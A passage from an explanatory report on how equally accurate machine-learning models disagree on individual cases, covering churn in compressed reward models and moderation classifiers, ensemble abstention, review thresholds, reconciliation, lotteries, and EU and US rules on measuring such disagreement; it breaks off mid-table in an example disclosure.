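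The formula is better for finding fragile decisions than for counting them. It predicted too many flips for every reward model and too few for one chat model acting as a judge, where the predicted rate was 23.6% and the actual rate was 37.6%. Shewale and colleagues therefore recommend measuring churn directly. Churn measured on 200 cases predicted the churn rate on similar cases to within about one percentage point on average.

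### When the flips mattered

To test whether the changed decisions had any effect, Shewale and colleagues had the original and compressed versions of the one-billion-parameter model each choose the best of 64 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The versions chose different answers for 50.3% of the problems, or 34.5% without counting ties for the top score. Most of these differing choices were different write-ups of the same solution, and the final answer changed for only 4.5% of problems. The data did not establish whether either version chose more accurately.

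Flips did more damage when the wrong answers were persuasive. Another test paired each of 1,260 problems with one correct solution and three wrong ones that a language model had written to sound convincing. With one compression method, four of the smaller reward models together made 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. Compression raised the smallest model's error rate from 5.9% to 10.5%. But a different compression method made another family of reward models more accurate on this test, with 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones. Developers can't predict from the number of bits whether compression will help or hurt, so they have to test each combination of model and compression method.

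Training could resemble the second test more than the first, since a chat model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, including convincing mistakes. But Shewale and colleagues only tested choosing between finished mathematics answers, so their results don't show how a compressed reward model would affect the safety of a chat model trained with it.

Kaya gives churn less weight, treating it only as context for a change in the overall compliance rate. Mild compression to eight bits changed the judge's label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts across three chat models, with no statistically clear change in how often they complied. Two of the uncompressed models produced identical text when the test was repeated, so random sampling doesn't explain the changed labels. Kaya therefore argues that a changed label on one prompt isn't evidence that compression affected safety.

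The two positions fit different purposes. An evaluator who wants to know whether a compressed model is less safe on average should compare the change in its failure rate with the change under mild compression. A company that has blocked particular failures needs to know the churn, because its list of blocked prompts can become obsolete even when the flips cancel out on average.

### Content moderation

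Models that remove harmful posts can also disagree after retraining, so whether someone's post stays online can depend on the training run. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned a small language model 40 times to detect toxic text, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. These versions gave conflicting decisions on about 30% of texts.

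Like ambiguity, that figure can grow as more versions are compared. Several of the test collections were also designed to be difficult for automated moderation, so the versions would probably disagree less about ordinary posts. But difficult texts don't explain all of the disagreement, because the versions also disagreed about texts on which all the human annotators agreed.

The conflict affected 38% of texts about race and 20% of texts that were hostile to women or men. Gomez and colleagues call such a difference discriminatory. The groups are the people a text is about, who may not have written it, so the difference could mean unequal protection from abuse, unequal freedom to discuss a subject, or both.

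Later research has compared different moderation systems instead of reruns of one. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The average score for the same hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 across systems. Part of this gap may come from differences in how companies scale their scores, which platforms could offset by choosing different thresholds. Hate about sexual orientation was among the categories on which the systems agreed most, whereas Gomez and colleagues had found more conflict on LGBTQ topics than on texts hostile to women or men. A platform therefore can't assume that the groups with the most disagreement in one study will have the most in its own system.

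Newer models can also apply a written policy and cite the rules behind a decision. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), 95–96% of each model's decisions stayed the same when the instructions became more or less detailed, and different models usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules from the platform's policy. A human reviewer can examine those citations, which a toxicity label alone doesn't provide. Neither of these later studies retrained a model with a new seed, so they don't show whether the 30% figure would be lower today.

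### What a safety report should add

A safety report should first give the number of training runs behind each result. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that most of its results come from a single model because retraining costs much more than testing. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) points out that error bars based on test samples can understate the variation between runs, so it also includes an analysis that counts each training run as one observation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a capability study, variation between runs was about twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

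A single training run can give an effect the wrong sign. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) using the same objective and three different random seeds. One measure of how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs.

Three runs per method may still be too few to show that one method is safer. A common test compares the observed difference between methods with the differences from every other way of dividing the runs into two groups. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the groups gives an equally large difference, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. The minimum is 0.03 with four runs per method and 0.008 with five. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

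The second addition is agreement on individual prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained a filter for unsafe content with three seeds and reported how much its F1 score varied. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, so three filters can have almost the same F1 and still miss different harmful prompts. Publishing every run's label or failure rate for each prompt would let readers check whether this happened. Developers who claim that a new version is equally safe should also report the conditional flip rate and an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

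Finally, readers need to know what the developer held fixed:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the models share a base model | A new pretraining run changes which prompts succeed, even with the same seed |
| Which later training stages changed, and whether the data or only the seed differed | Reordering examples is a much weaker test than changing the data |
| Compression method and software | Copies with the same number of bits can behave differently |
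| Number of answers per prompt and sampling settings | Random word choice can look like a difference between models |
| Judge, labelling rules and a human check | The judge can greatly overstate or understate the failure rate |

Most developers can't afford to pretrain a large model twice, but they can rerun post-training several times. If they do, they should state that their findings about particular prompts apply only to models built from that base model.

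## What to do with cases on which models disagree

After an audit, a bank may have a list of applicants whose outcome depends on which model it uses. It still has to decide each application, and it can do so in several ways:

| Option | Main cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the disagreement and use one model | Chance decides some outcomes | The stakes are low, or people can try elsewhere |
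| Combine several models | Training and running all of them | Most of the disagreement comes from differences between training runs |
| Abstain and send the case to a person | Reviewers' time, and delay for the applicant | Few cases are contested, and reviewers can find out things the models don't know |
| Correct the models with new data | Fresh cases with known outcomes | Outcomes become known for everyone, and soon |
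| Choose at random | Decisions that are harder to explain | There are more qualified people than places |

### Accepting the disagreement or averaging it out

Using a single model can be defensible. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. A refused borrower may also get a loan from a lender with a different model. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) discuss this argument but think medicine is different, because patients are entitled to consistent, evidence-based treatment and can't meaningfully consent to a decision that would have been different under an equally good model.

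Averaging scores or taking a majority vote makes the outcome depend less on any one training run. Suppose that 60% of the models the bank's training process could produce would approve an applicant. Two single models disagree about that applicant 48% of the time. Two majority votes of 11 models each disagree 37% of the time, and two votes of 101 models each disagree about 4% of the time. Close cases therefore need a large ensemble, and voting doesn't help if the possible models split evenly. Both methods give every applicant an answer, and the bank needs no reviewers.

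### Answering only when the majority is reliable

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proposed an ensemble that abstains when the vote is too close. It works as follows:

1. Train several models that differ in some arbitrary respect, such as the seed.
2. Count their votes on a case.
3. Calculate how likely a fair coin would be to split the votes between the two most popular answers at least this unevenly.
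4. If that probability is at most α, usually 5%, give the majority answer. Otherwise abstain.

The procedure comes with a guarantee. For any one case, the chance of giving an answer other than the one most possible models would give is at most α. If the ensemble abstains on at most a share β of cases on average, two such ensembles differ on at most

2(α + β)

of cases, where an abstention by only one of them counts as a difference. With α at 5% and β at 4%, the limit is 18%.

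The results were much better than this limit. Black and colleagues used seven datasets, mostly about credit and medicine. Among single networks that differed only in their seeds, at least one pair disagreed on 57% of test cases in a small German credit dataset and on 4% to 10% in the others. With ten or more networks per ensemble, no two ensembles gave conflicting answers to any test case, though they abstained on some:

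| Networks in the ensemble | Votes needed (two possible answers) | Abstention, German credit data | Abstention, other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 2.6–5.9% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 1.8–4.2% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 1.4–3.6% |

Five networks are too few because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% limit (α). A bank that can train only five would have to accept a higher α.

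Abstaining also raised accuracy on the remaining cases. On the German credit data, the ten-network ensemble answered 70.9% of cases and got about 81% of those right (57.6% of all cases). An ordinary vote that answered every case was right 74.6% of the time.

The guarantee covers only the source of variation that the developer chose. An ensemble of models trained with different random seeds can give the same answer when retrained with new seeds, but a different answer if the bank collects another sample of borrowers. The test also accepts a narrow majority if it is reliable. With 1,000 models, 532 votes would be enough, even though nearly half of the models disagree. A bank that wants to review every applicant on whom the models substantially disagree should therefore also set a minimum majority, as Cooper and colleagues did with their minimum level of self-consistency.

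### Abstention on medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and network type, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network type on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound dataset had only 546 training images and 156 test images.

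The networks may not all have been equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues used a lenient standard, treating two networks as indistinguishable if the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlapped. When they compared networks image by image, the best abdominal CT network of one type differed significantly from 88% of the others. Choosing the best of 50 by its score on the same test images exaggerates its lead, but some of the disagreement may still have come from networks that a hospital would have good reason to reject.

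They then built ensembles of two, five and ten networks that gave a diagnosis only when every member agreed. Larger ensembles answered fewer cases, but their answers were generally more accurate. On abdominal CT scans, two single networks of one type agreed on 93.3% of images. When a ten-network ensemble of that type gave a diagnosis, a second such ensemble gave the same one 95.9% of the time. The second ensemble abstained in some of the remaining cases, so the rate of conflicting diagnoses was below 4.1%. On breast ultrasounds, agreement for two network types was about two points lower between ensembles than between single networks, which abstentions by the second ensemble could also explain.

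Requiring unanimity can't remove errors that all the models make. On the chest X-rays, the best network of one type was wrong on 16.8% of labels, but two networks of that type disagreed on only 3.3%, so disagreement was a very poor estimate of error. By the formula that links error to disagreement, the two networks shared roughly nine in ten of their errors.

Improving the model sometimes reduced disagreement without any abstention. On retinal scans, using a larger network raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed by 9.9 points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement barely changed. A hospital should therefore look for a more accurate model before it pays for many copies of a less accurate one.

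### Using fragility as well as votes

A vote count treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 alike. Banerjee and colleagues use the scores themselves and subtract a penalty for fragile predictions:

consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average change in a model's score under small changes to the input

A case's consistency is the ensemble's margin minus the average amount by which small changes to the case move a model's score. The margin is the distance between the ensemble's average score and a threshold of 0.5. To measure the movement, every model scores many slightly altered copies of the case. Suppose ten models give an applicant an average score of 0.80, which is a margin of 0.30. If small changes move a model's score by 0.05 on average, consistency is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If they move it by 0.20, consistency is 0.10. A bank that requires a minimum of 0.15 would decide the application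 automatically if the movement were 0.05 and send it to a reviewer if it were 0.20.

In one test, language models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT with different seeds, then drew 500 random ensembles of each size. Their detailed results give the following averages, as shares of all cases:

| Models | Wrong answers not sent to review | Wrong answers sent to review | Right answers sent to review |
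|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 10.5% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| All 100 | 1.7% | 12.7% | 25.3% |

Going from one model to ten cut missed errors by more than half, and most of that improvement was already present with three models. But the share of cases sent to reviewers also grew, from about 21% to 31%. A single model with a stricter minimum would also have sent more cases to review and might have caught some of the same errors. The experiment held the minimum almost constant instead of the number of reviews, so it doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from using more models.

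The improvement was smaller on data about a bank's marketing campaign, where the models predicted whether a customer would open a term deposit. An ensemble of ten models missed errors on 8.2% of cases, compared with 10.2% for one model. The errors it missed were still 44% of all the ensemble's mistakes.

Some errors go undetected because every model is confidently wrong. If all the models give a bad borrower a score near 1, and small changes to the application don't change the scores, the margin is as large as possible and the penalty is close to zero. A good borrower about whom the models are rightly confident looks exactly the same, so no rule based only on the models' outputs can separate the two. The bank therefore still needs to check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

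### Setting the review threshold

How much disagreement should trigger a review depends on what reviews and mistakes cost. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *w* the cost of a wrong decision, *p* the chance that the automatic decision is wrong, and *h* the chance that the reviewer is wrong. An automatic decision has an expected cost of *pw*, and a review costs *r* + *hw*. A review is worthwhile if

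*p* > *r*/*w* + *h*

Suppose a review costs the bank €40, a wrong decision costs €400 on average, and reviewers get 5% of cases wrong. The bank should then review cases in which the automatic decision has more than a 15% chance of being wrong (40/400 + 0.05).

To turn this into a rule about disagreement, the bank groups past applicants by conflict ratio and measures how often the majority decision was wrong in each group. With invented figures for 1,000 applicants:

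| Conflict ratio | Applicants | Majority decision wrong | Cost if automatic | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 4% | €12,800 | €48,000 |
| Above 0, up to 0.10 | 100 | 12% | €4,800 | €6,000 |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.30 | 60 | 25% | €6,000 | €3,600 |
| Above 0.30 | 40 | 45% | €7,200 | €2,400 |

The cheapest policy is to review the 100 applicants whose conflict ratio is above 0.10. It costs €23,600 in total, compared with €30,800 for reviewing no one and €60,000 for reviewing everyone. Reviewing every contested case would cost €24,800, so the exact threshold matters less than having one. The cheapest policy leaves 49 wrong decisions, including 32 about applicants on whom all the models agreed.

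The result depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. They see the hardest cases, so their error rate could be much higher than 5%. In the most contested group, a review stops being worthwhile if reviewers are wrong more than 35% of the time. The bank should measure their accuracy on contested cases and give them information the models lack, such as an explanation of a missed payment. The cost of a wrong decision should include the applicant's loss, because a wrongful refusal may cost the bank very little. If wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals have very different costs, the bank needs a separate calculation for each.

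When costs are too hard to estimate, Banerjee and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the share of cases the organisation is willing to review, then choosing the highest minimum consistency that keeps reviews within that limit.

### Resolving the conflict with data

When two models give different probabilities, past outcomes can show that at least one of them is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this into a procedure called Reconcile. The user chooses how large a difference in scores counts as a disagreement, ε, and what share of people with such a disagreement is tolerable, α. The procedure then repeats these steps:

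1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Split them into those to whom model A gives the higher score and those to whom model B does.
3. In each group, compare the average outcome with each model's average score.
4. Choose the model and group with the largest error, measured as the group's share of the population times the squared gap between average score and average outcome.
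5. Add the gap to that model's score for everyone in the group, so that the model is right about the group on average.

Suppose model A gives higher scores than model B to 200 of 1,000 past borrowers. For these 200, A's average predicted chance of repayment is 80% and B's is 60%, but 65% repaid. A is off by 15 points and B by 5, so the procedure lowers A's score for each of the 200 by 15 points. A's average squared error over all 1,000 borrowers falls by 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. The models' average scores for this group are now only 5 points apart.

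The process must end because every correction reduces a model's squared error by at least αε²/16, and squared error can't fall below zero. Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. Disagreement persists in practice because developers restrict themselves to one kind of model, such as linear models. A corrected model may no longer be of that kind, so a lender that chose a model for its simplicity could lose that simplicity.

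Reconcile also needs data that neither model was trained on. The amount doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, but it grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With α at 5% and ε at 0.1, that expression is 800,000, which is only a rough scale for the theoretical guarantee. A smaller sample may work in practice. To correct its models for the applicants it normally refuses, a bank would also have to lend to some of them.

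The procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that their predictions will be correct. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God decided in advance, at random, which days would be rainy. No one could tell the two worlds apart from past weather, so two forecasters could agree on 50% for every day even if rain was certain on half of them.

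Models whose scores agree to within ε can still lead to opposite decisions when those scores are near the threshold. Du and colleagues extended the procedure in 2024 so that the models also agree on the resulting action.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, built the first working version of the reconciliation procedure and tested it on five datasets common in fairness research, including COMPAS and the German credit data. They created pairs of models with similar accuracy and conflicting predictions, and report that the procedure quickly made the models in each pair almost identical. They also reconciled more than two models in sequence, and say this has an advantage over ordinary ensembles. If one model is accurate for a large enough minority group, the procedure can pass that accuracy on to the others, whereas averaging might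 let the less accurate majority of models outweigh it.

Some people will still get conflicting scores at the end. Roth and colleagues suggest sending their cases to a panel of experts or using the more favourable score. Both options are practical only because few people remain. They also propose letting outsiders challenge a model after launch. A challenger would identify a group for which the predictions seem wrong, and the developer would check the claim against reserved data. If the group is large enough and the error is real, the developer would correct the model.

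### When there are not enough places

A lender can approve everyone who seems likely to repay, but an employer with ten vacancies and 25 qualified applicants must turn away 15 of them. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose the ten, so even a perfect prediction of who is qualified wouldn't determine whom to hire.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, use that term for the existence of many selections that are equally good, or nearly so, because they contain about the same number of qualified people. If *n*′ of *n* applicants are qualified, and a selection of *k* people includes *k*′ qualified ones, the number of equally good selections is

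C(*n*′, *k*′) × C(*n* − *n*′, *k* − *k*′)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. With ten applicants, six of them qualified, there are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to fill five places with four qualified people and one unqualified person.

Combining or reconciling models still produces a single ranking, so an employer who always hires the top ten will keep rejecting the same qualified people. A more stable ranking makes their exclusion more certain. In a case study of allocating healthcare places, Jain and colleagues found that similarly accurate models produced selections that poorly represented the full range of equally good ones. The models missed many less discriminatory selections and kept excluding some of the same people. An ensemble's selection was also unrepresentative.

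Lotteries are the main alternative. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing a model at random from those that are equally good, so that different organisations don't all exclude the same people. Jain, Creel and Wilson propose using such models to find people whose predictions vary a lot, and randomising the decisions about them. A lottery can also weight each person's chances by the predictions, so that stronger candidates are more likely to succeed.

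Suppose a health programme has 100 places. Every model puts the same 60 patients in its top 100, and another 80 patients make the top 100 under some models but not others. The programme could admit the 60 and draw lots for the other 40 places, which gives each of the 80 patients a 50% chance. Using a single model would instead guarantee places to 40 of them and exclude the other 40. If all 80 are equally likely to benefit, the lottery doesn't reduce the expected benefit. If they aren't, an unweighted draw will admit some patients who need the programme less.

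Jain and colleagues argue that a model serving the decision-maker's purpose isn't arbitrary, but that using it everywhere can still be unfair, as can ignoring the claims of equally qualified individuals. Their argument applies to allocating scarce places but not to diagnosis, because a random answer doesn't help a patient who needs the right one.

A lottery among candidates on whom the models disagree can't help people whom every model ranks too low. A patient who has rarely been able to afford a doctor may have a thin medical record, which may lead all the models to underestimate how ill the patient is. A care programme could reserve some places for a draw among everyone who meets a basic medical criterion, at the risk of admitting more people who don't need the care.

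## What the law requires and what has been proposed

A bank has to know which applications its models disagree on before it can review those cases, combine the models or draw lots. None of the best-known rules (the EU's AI Act, New York City's hiring-audit law and US guidance on bank models) requires it to calculate a disagreement rate, a conflict ratio or any similar figure. The calls for such figures come from scholars. Auditors have no legal duty to measure disagreement either, and researchers made the measurements in the COMPAS and Catalan prison records.

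| Rule or proposal | Kind | What it means for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, but these duties do not apply yet | Requires accuracy information and names no measure of disagreement |
| Conflict ratios for organisations that use high-risk systems | Scholars' proposal under the AI Act | Would show how comparable models vote on each person |
| Duty to search for less discriminatory models | Scholars' proposal for US law | Would compare models by their effect on groups |
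| New York City hiring audits | City law | Compare groups under a single tool |
| US guidance on bank models (2011) | Supervisors' guidance | Recommended comparison with other models but set no figure |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for high-risk systems, including many used in education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a loan model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

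Three articles matter here:

- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation for the authorities, and Annex IV lists what it must contain.
- Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's capabilities and limitations to deployers.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. This doesn't clearly cover churn, because accuracy can stay the same while individual decisions flip. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page doesn't specify an accuracy metric or mention comparing a model with its alternatives.

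### The argument for conflict ratios

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act nevertheless gives providers a reason to measure disagreement. They start with how the Commission defined accuracy when it asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act. The Commission defined it as a system's capability to perform its task, and warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which usually means the share of correct predictions. Good performance therefore depends on the system's purpose. A skin cancer detector may need to miss as few cancers as possible, while a filter for job applications may need to avoid disadvantaging protected groups.

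They also conclude that average accuracy over a test set is not enough information, because Annex IV refers to degrees of accuracy for "specific persons" and Article 13 has similar wording. If comparably accurate models split evenly on Maria's loan application, they can't make a reliable prediction about her, however well they perform overall. On this view, the conflict ratio measures performance for one person.

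A provider can't test its system on the people who will apply to the bank next year. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore want providers to give deployers a tool that calculates a conflict ratio for every applicant, using a few stored alternative models. When the models disagree strongly about an applicant, they say the bank should involve a person or reconsider using the system for such decisions, rather than rely on an automated decision.

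### What the full wording adds

The quotations behind this argument leave out four words of the phrase "specific persons or groups of persons", which appears on the European Commission's *Annex IV* and *Article 13* pages. Frohnapfel and colleagues mark the omission, but the full phrase weakens their case because a provider could report accuracy separately for younger and older applicants and plausibly claim to have done what the law requires. Article 13 also requires this information only "when appropriate".

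The wording gives Frohnapfel and colleagues some support, because "specific persons" should mean something different from "groups of persons", or lawmakers would not have needed both. But the provision concerns the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and a provider usually knows them only as a type, such as applicants for small loans. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act contains no method for choosing the specific persons. They also doubt that a provider's tests on individuals would carry over to the people a deployer assesses. A provider may therefore report conflict ratios under this wording but isn't clearly required to.

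A conflict ratio is also an incomplete measure of accuracy, because it is zero when every model is wrong about the same person. An authority that used it to measure individual accuracy would then conclude that the system works well for that person.

Other parts of the Act may support the proposal better. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A conflict ratio would help because the bank could see from it how far a decision depends on the choice of model. For updates, Annex IV requires the provider to document how a version relates to earlier ones, what relevant changes it has made and why it made its key design choices. An authority reading those documents could reasonably ask how many decisions an update flipped, although the provider is not required to have counted them.

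Cost is a practical objection. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* points out that training enough models to capture the disagreement can be impractical for large systems, such as the complex models that the recruitment company HireVue has used to assess written answers and video interviews. Collecting new data can also be too expensive, and models trained on the same data share its flaws. The Act also sets no tolerance for deciding which models are comparable. A provider that wanted low conflict ratios could choose a very strict tolerance or vary only the random seed.

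### When the duties start, and the missing accuracy standard

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union that July, postponed them:

- to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include lending, hiring and education
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

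The amendments left Article 13, Article 15 and Annex IV unchanged, though smaller companies may now provide the Annex IV documentation in simplified form. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption could matter for churn. The recital that explains it refers to changes in a system's design and doesn't mention retraining. A bank might argue that retraining the same kind of model on newer loans leaves the design unchanged, even if it reverses many decisions.

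Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption takes effect only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the main standards. One on quality management has already been published, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg. The accuracy standard is further behind. An earlier draft covered accuracy and robustness together, and comments on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a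 listing from Serbia's standards institute. Accuracy now has a separate document, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists that project's start date as 4 August 2026.

The summary in StandICT's *AI trustworthiness framework* promises terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for all sectors, but does not mention disagreement. If the drafters included a disagreement measure, many providers would probably adopt it to benefit from the presumption of conformity. The standard would then need to specify a tolerance and a way of finding comparable models, or else two providers' figures could not be compared.

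### Less discriminatory models in US law

In the United States, legal scholars have mainly used the existence of many equally accurate models to argue about discrimination between groups. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. An employment case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that the practice has a disproportionately bad effect on a protected group.
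2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that meets the same need with less harm.

Suppose an employer has two screening models that predict job performance equally well. Both select 60% of men, but model A selects 42% of women and model B selects 51%. The employer will struggle to argue that it needs A when B works just as well.

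*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before they use a model. A company defending a model with a discriminatory effect would have to show that it had searched. This would shift work to the company from the person suing, who usually has neither the training data nor the means to build alternatives. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) argues that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model will work, so courts would have to judge what is reasonable.

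A general duty to search remains a proposal, and no federal statute imposes one. Federal support for disparate-impact claims has also weakened. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing such claims from its rules on equal access to credit. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employees can still bring these claims under the Civil Rights Act.

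Even a legally required search would not produce a disagreement figure, because it compares group totals. Switching from A to B raises the share of women selected by nine percentage points, but it could change the result for a much larger share of women, with some losing a place and others gaining one. A company that has trained dozens of models for such a search could calculate conflict ratios from them with little extra work.

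### Hiring audits and bank guidance

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. For model A, the ratio for women is 42/60, or 0.70. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

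These calculations concern one tool at a time, so they can't reveal disagreement between versions.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk. It recommended benchmarking, which means comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models. Banks were supposed to investigate large discrepancies. A bank validator who followed this advice could have compared two loan models case by case, but the guidance set no disagreement measure or limit. It was meant to protect banks from the consequences of bad models, so it gave refused applicants no right to see the comparison.

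### Is an arbitrary decision wrong in itself?

Whether the law should require more depends partly on what is wrong with an arbitrary decision. Creel and Hellman think an isolated one usually wrongs nobody. They are more concerned about many organisations relying on the same system, because a single arbitrary choice by its developer can then exclude someone from a whole range of opportunities. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* notes that they call such systems "algorithmic leviathans".

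Suppose 30% of comparable models would refuse Maria. If five banks each picked a model independently, the chance that all five would refuse her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all bought the same model, the chance would be 30%.

One reply is that unpredictability can harm people even when only one organisation is involved. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* gives the example of job seekers whose predictions vary a lot between models. They can't learn from past results which applications are worth their effort, while other candidates can. Advice on how to get a better result may also become useless after the model is updated.

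Another reply concerns people who can't go to a different decision-maker, such as prisoners seeking parole. Creel and Hellman's exception for people with a right to a non-arbitrary decision may cover many such cases. If so, their view gives little reason to oppose regulating disagreement in public services. The problem of justification that Black, Raghavan and Barocas raised still applies to private lenders and employers.

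Disagreement can also have benefits. Frohnapfel and colleagues cite Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025) for the view that varied outcomes can promote diversity, although organisations still have to choose their models carefully. A law that pushed every bank towards the same predictions could make decisions more consistent but leave some people unable to borrow from any bank.

### When one group bears more of the arbitrariness

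*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* makes a narrower legal argument about hiring in Canada. It argues that more arbitrary decisions for a protected group can count as an adverse impact on that group and therefore as discrimination. The group's members face more uncertainty, even if employers hire them at the same rate as everyone else. The argument is a scholarly interpretation of Canadian law, and the paper also points to a lack of legal arguments against the harm arbitrariness does.

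The Canadian argument and Creel and Hellman's can support different groups. In the earlier example, all ten loan models refused the same five good borrowers in group 1, but they split evenly over ten good borrowers in group 2. The Canadian argument supports group 2, while Creel and Hellman's concern about exclusion supports group 1 if different banks use these models. An audit that reports only disagreement would miss group 1's problem, so it should also report how often the models are unanimous and wrong.

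In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2025), Meyer, Kim and colleagues surveyed laypeople. Respondents thought outcomes were less fair when equally good models conflicted, but they did not think the conflict made using a model inappropriate. They strongly opposed settling the conflict at random, or ignoring it and using a single model.

The second result is awkward for Creel and Hellman, who recommend randomisation as a remedy for systematic exclusion. A survey can't establish that lotteries are unfair, since people may reject one without considering who would otherwise lose every time. But an organisation that introduces a lottery will probably have to explain it. People's opposition to using a single model also suggests that they would want to know about disagreement between models, whether or not the law requires disclosure.

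### A model disclosure

A company can publish its disagreement figures without waiting for a legal duty. Readers need to know how it decided which models were comparable. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* offers a definition that allows for several performance measures at once. Two models are comparable if

difference on measure *i* ≤ tolerance *i*, for every measure *i*

A bank that selects models for both accuracy and a small gap in approval rates should therefore state a tolerance for each.

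The disclosure should also explain how the company chose the model it uses. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that a developer free to choose among equally accurate models can choose one that serves its own interests. Setting the selection rule and the tolerance before seeing the results makes this harder.

If a software company supplies the model, it can provide the information about the models, while the bank reports results for its own applicants and explains what it does with disputed cases. Here is an example with invented figures:

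| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model in service | Loan model, version 4, with 90.0% accuracy on 10,000 past borrowers. The bank chose it for its accuracy on a separate set of cases. |
| Models compared | 120 models of the same type, each with a new seed, different settings and a bootstrapped training sample. Of these, 100 met the tolerance. |
| Tolerance | At most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the model in service, which is the margin of error for 10,000 borrowers. The bank set this rule before training the models. |
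| Cases | 10,000 recent applicants, including those the bank refused |
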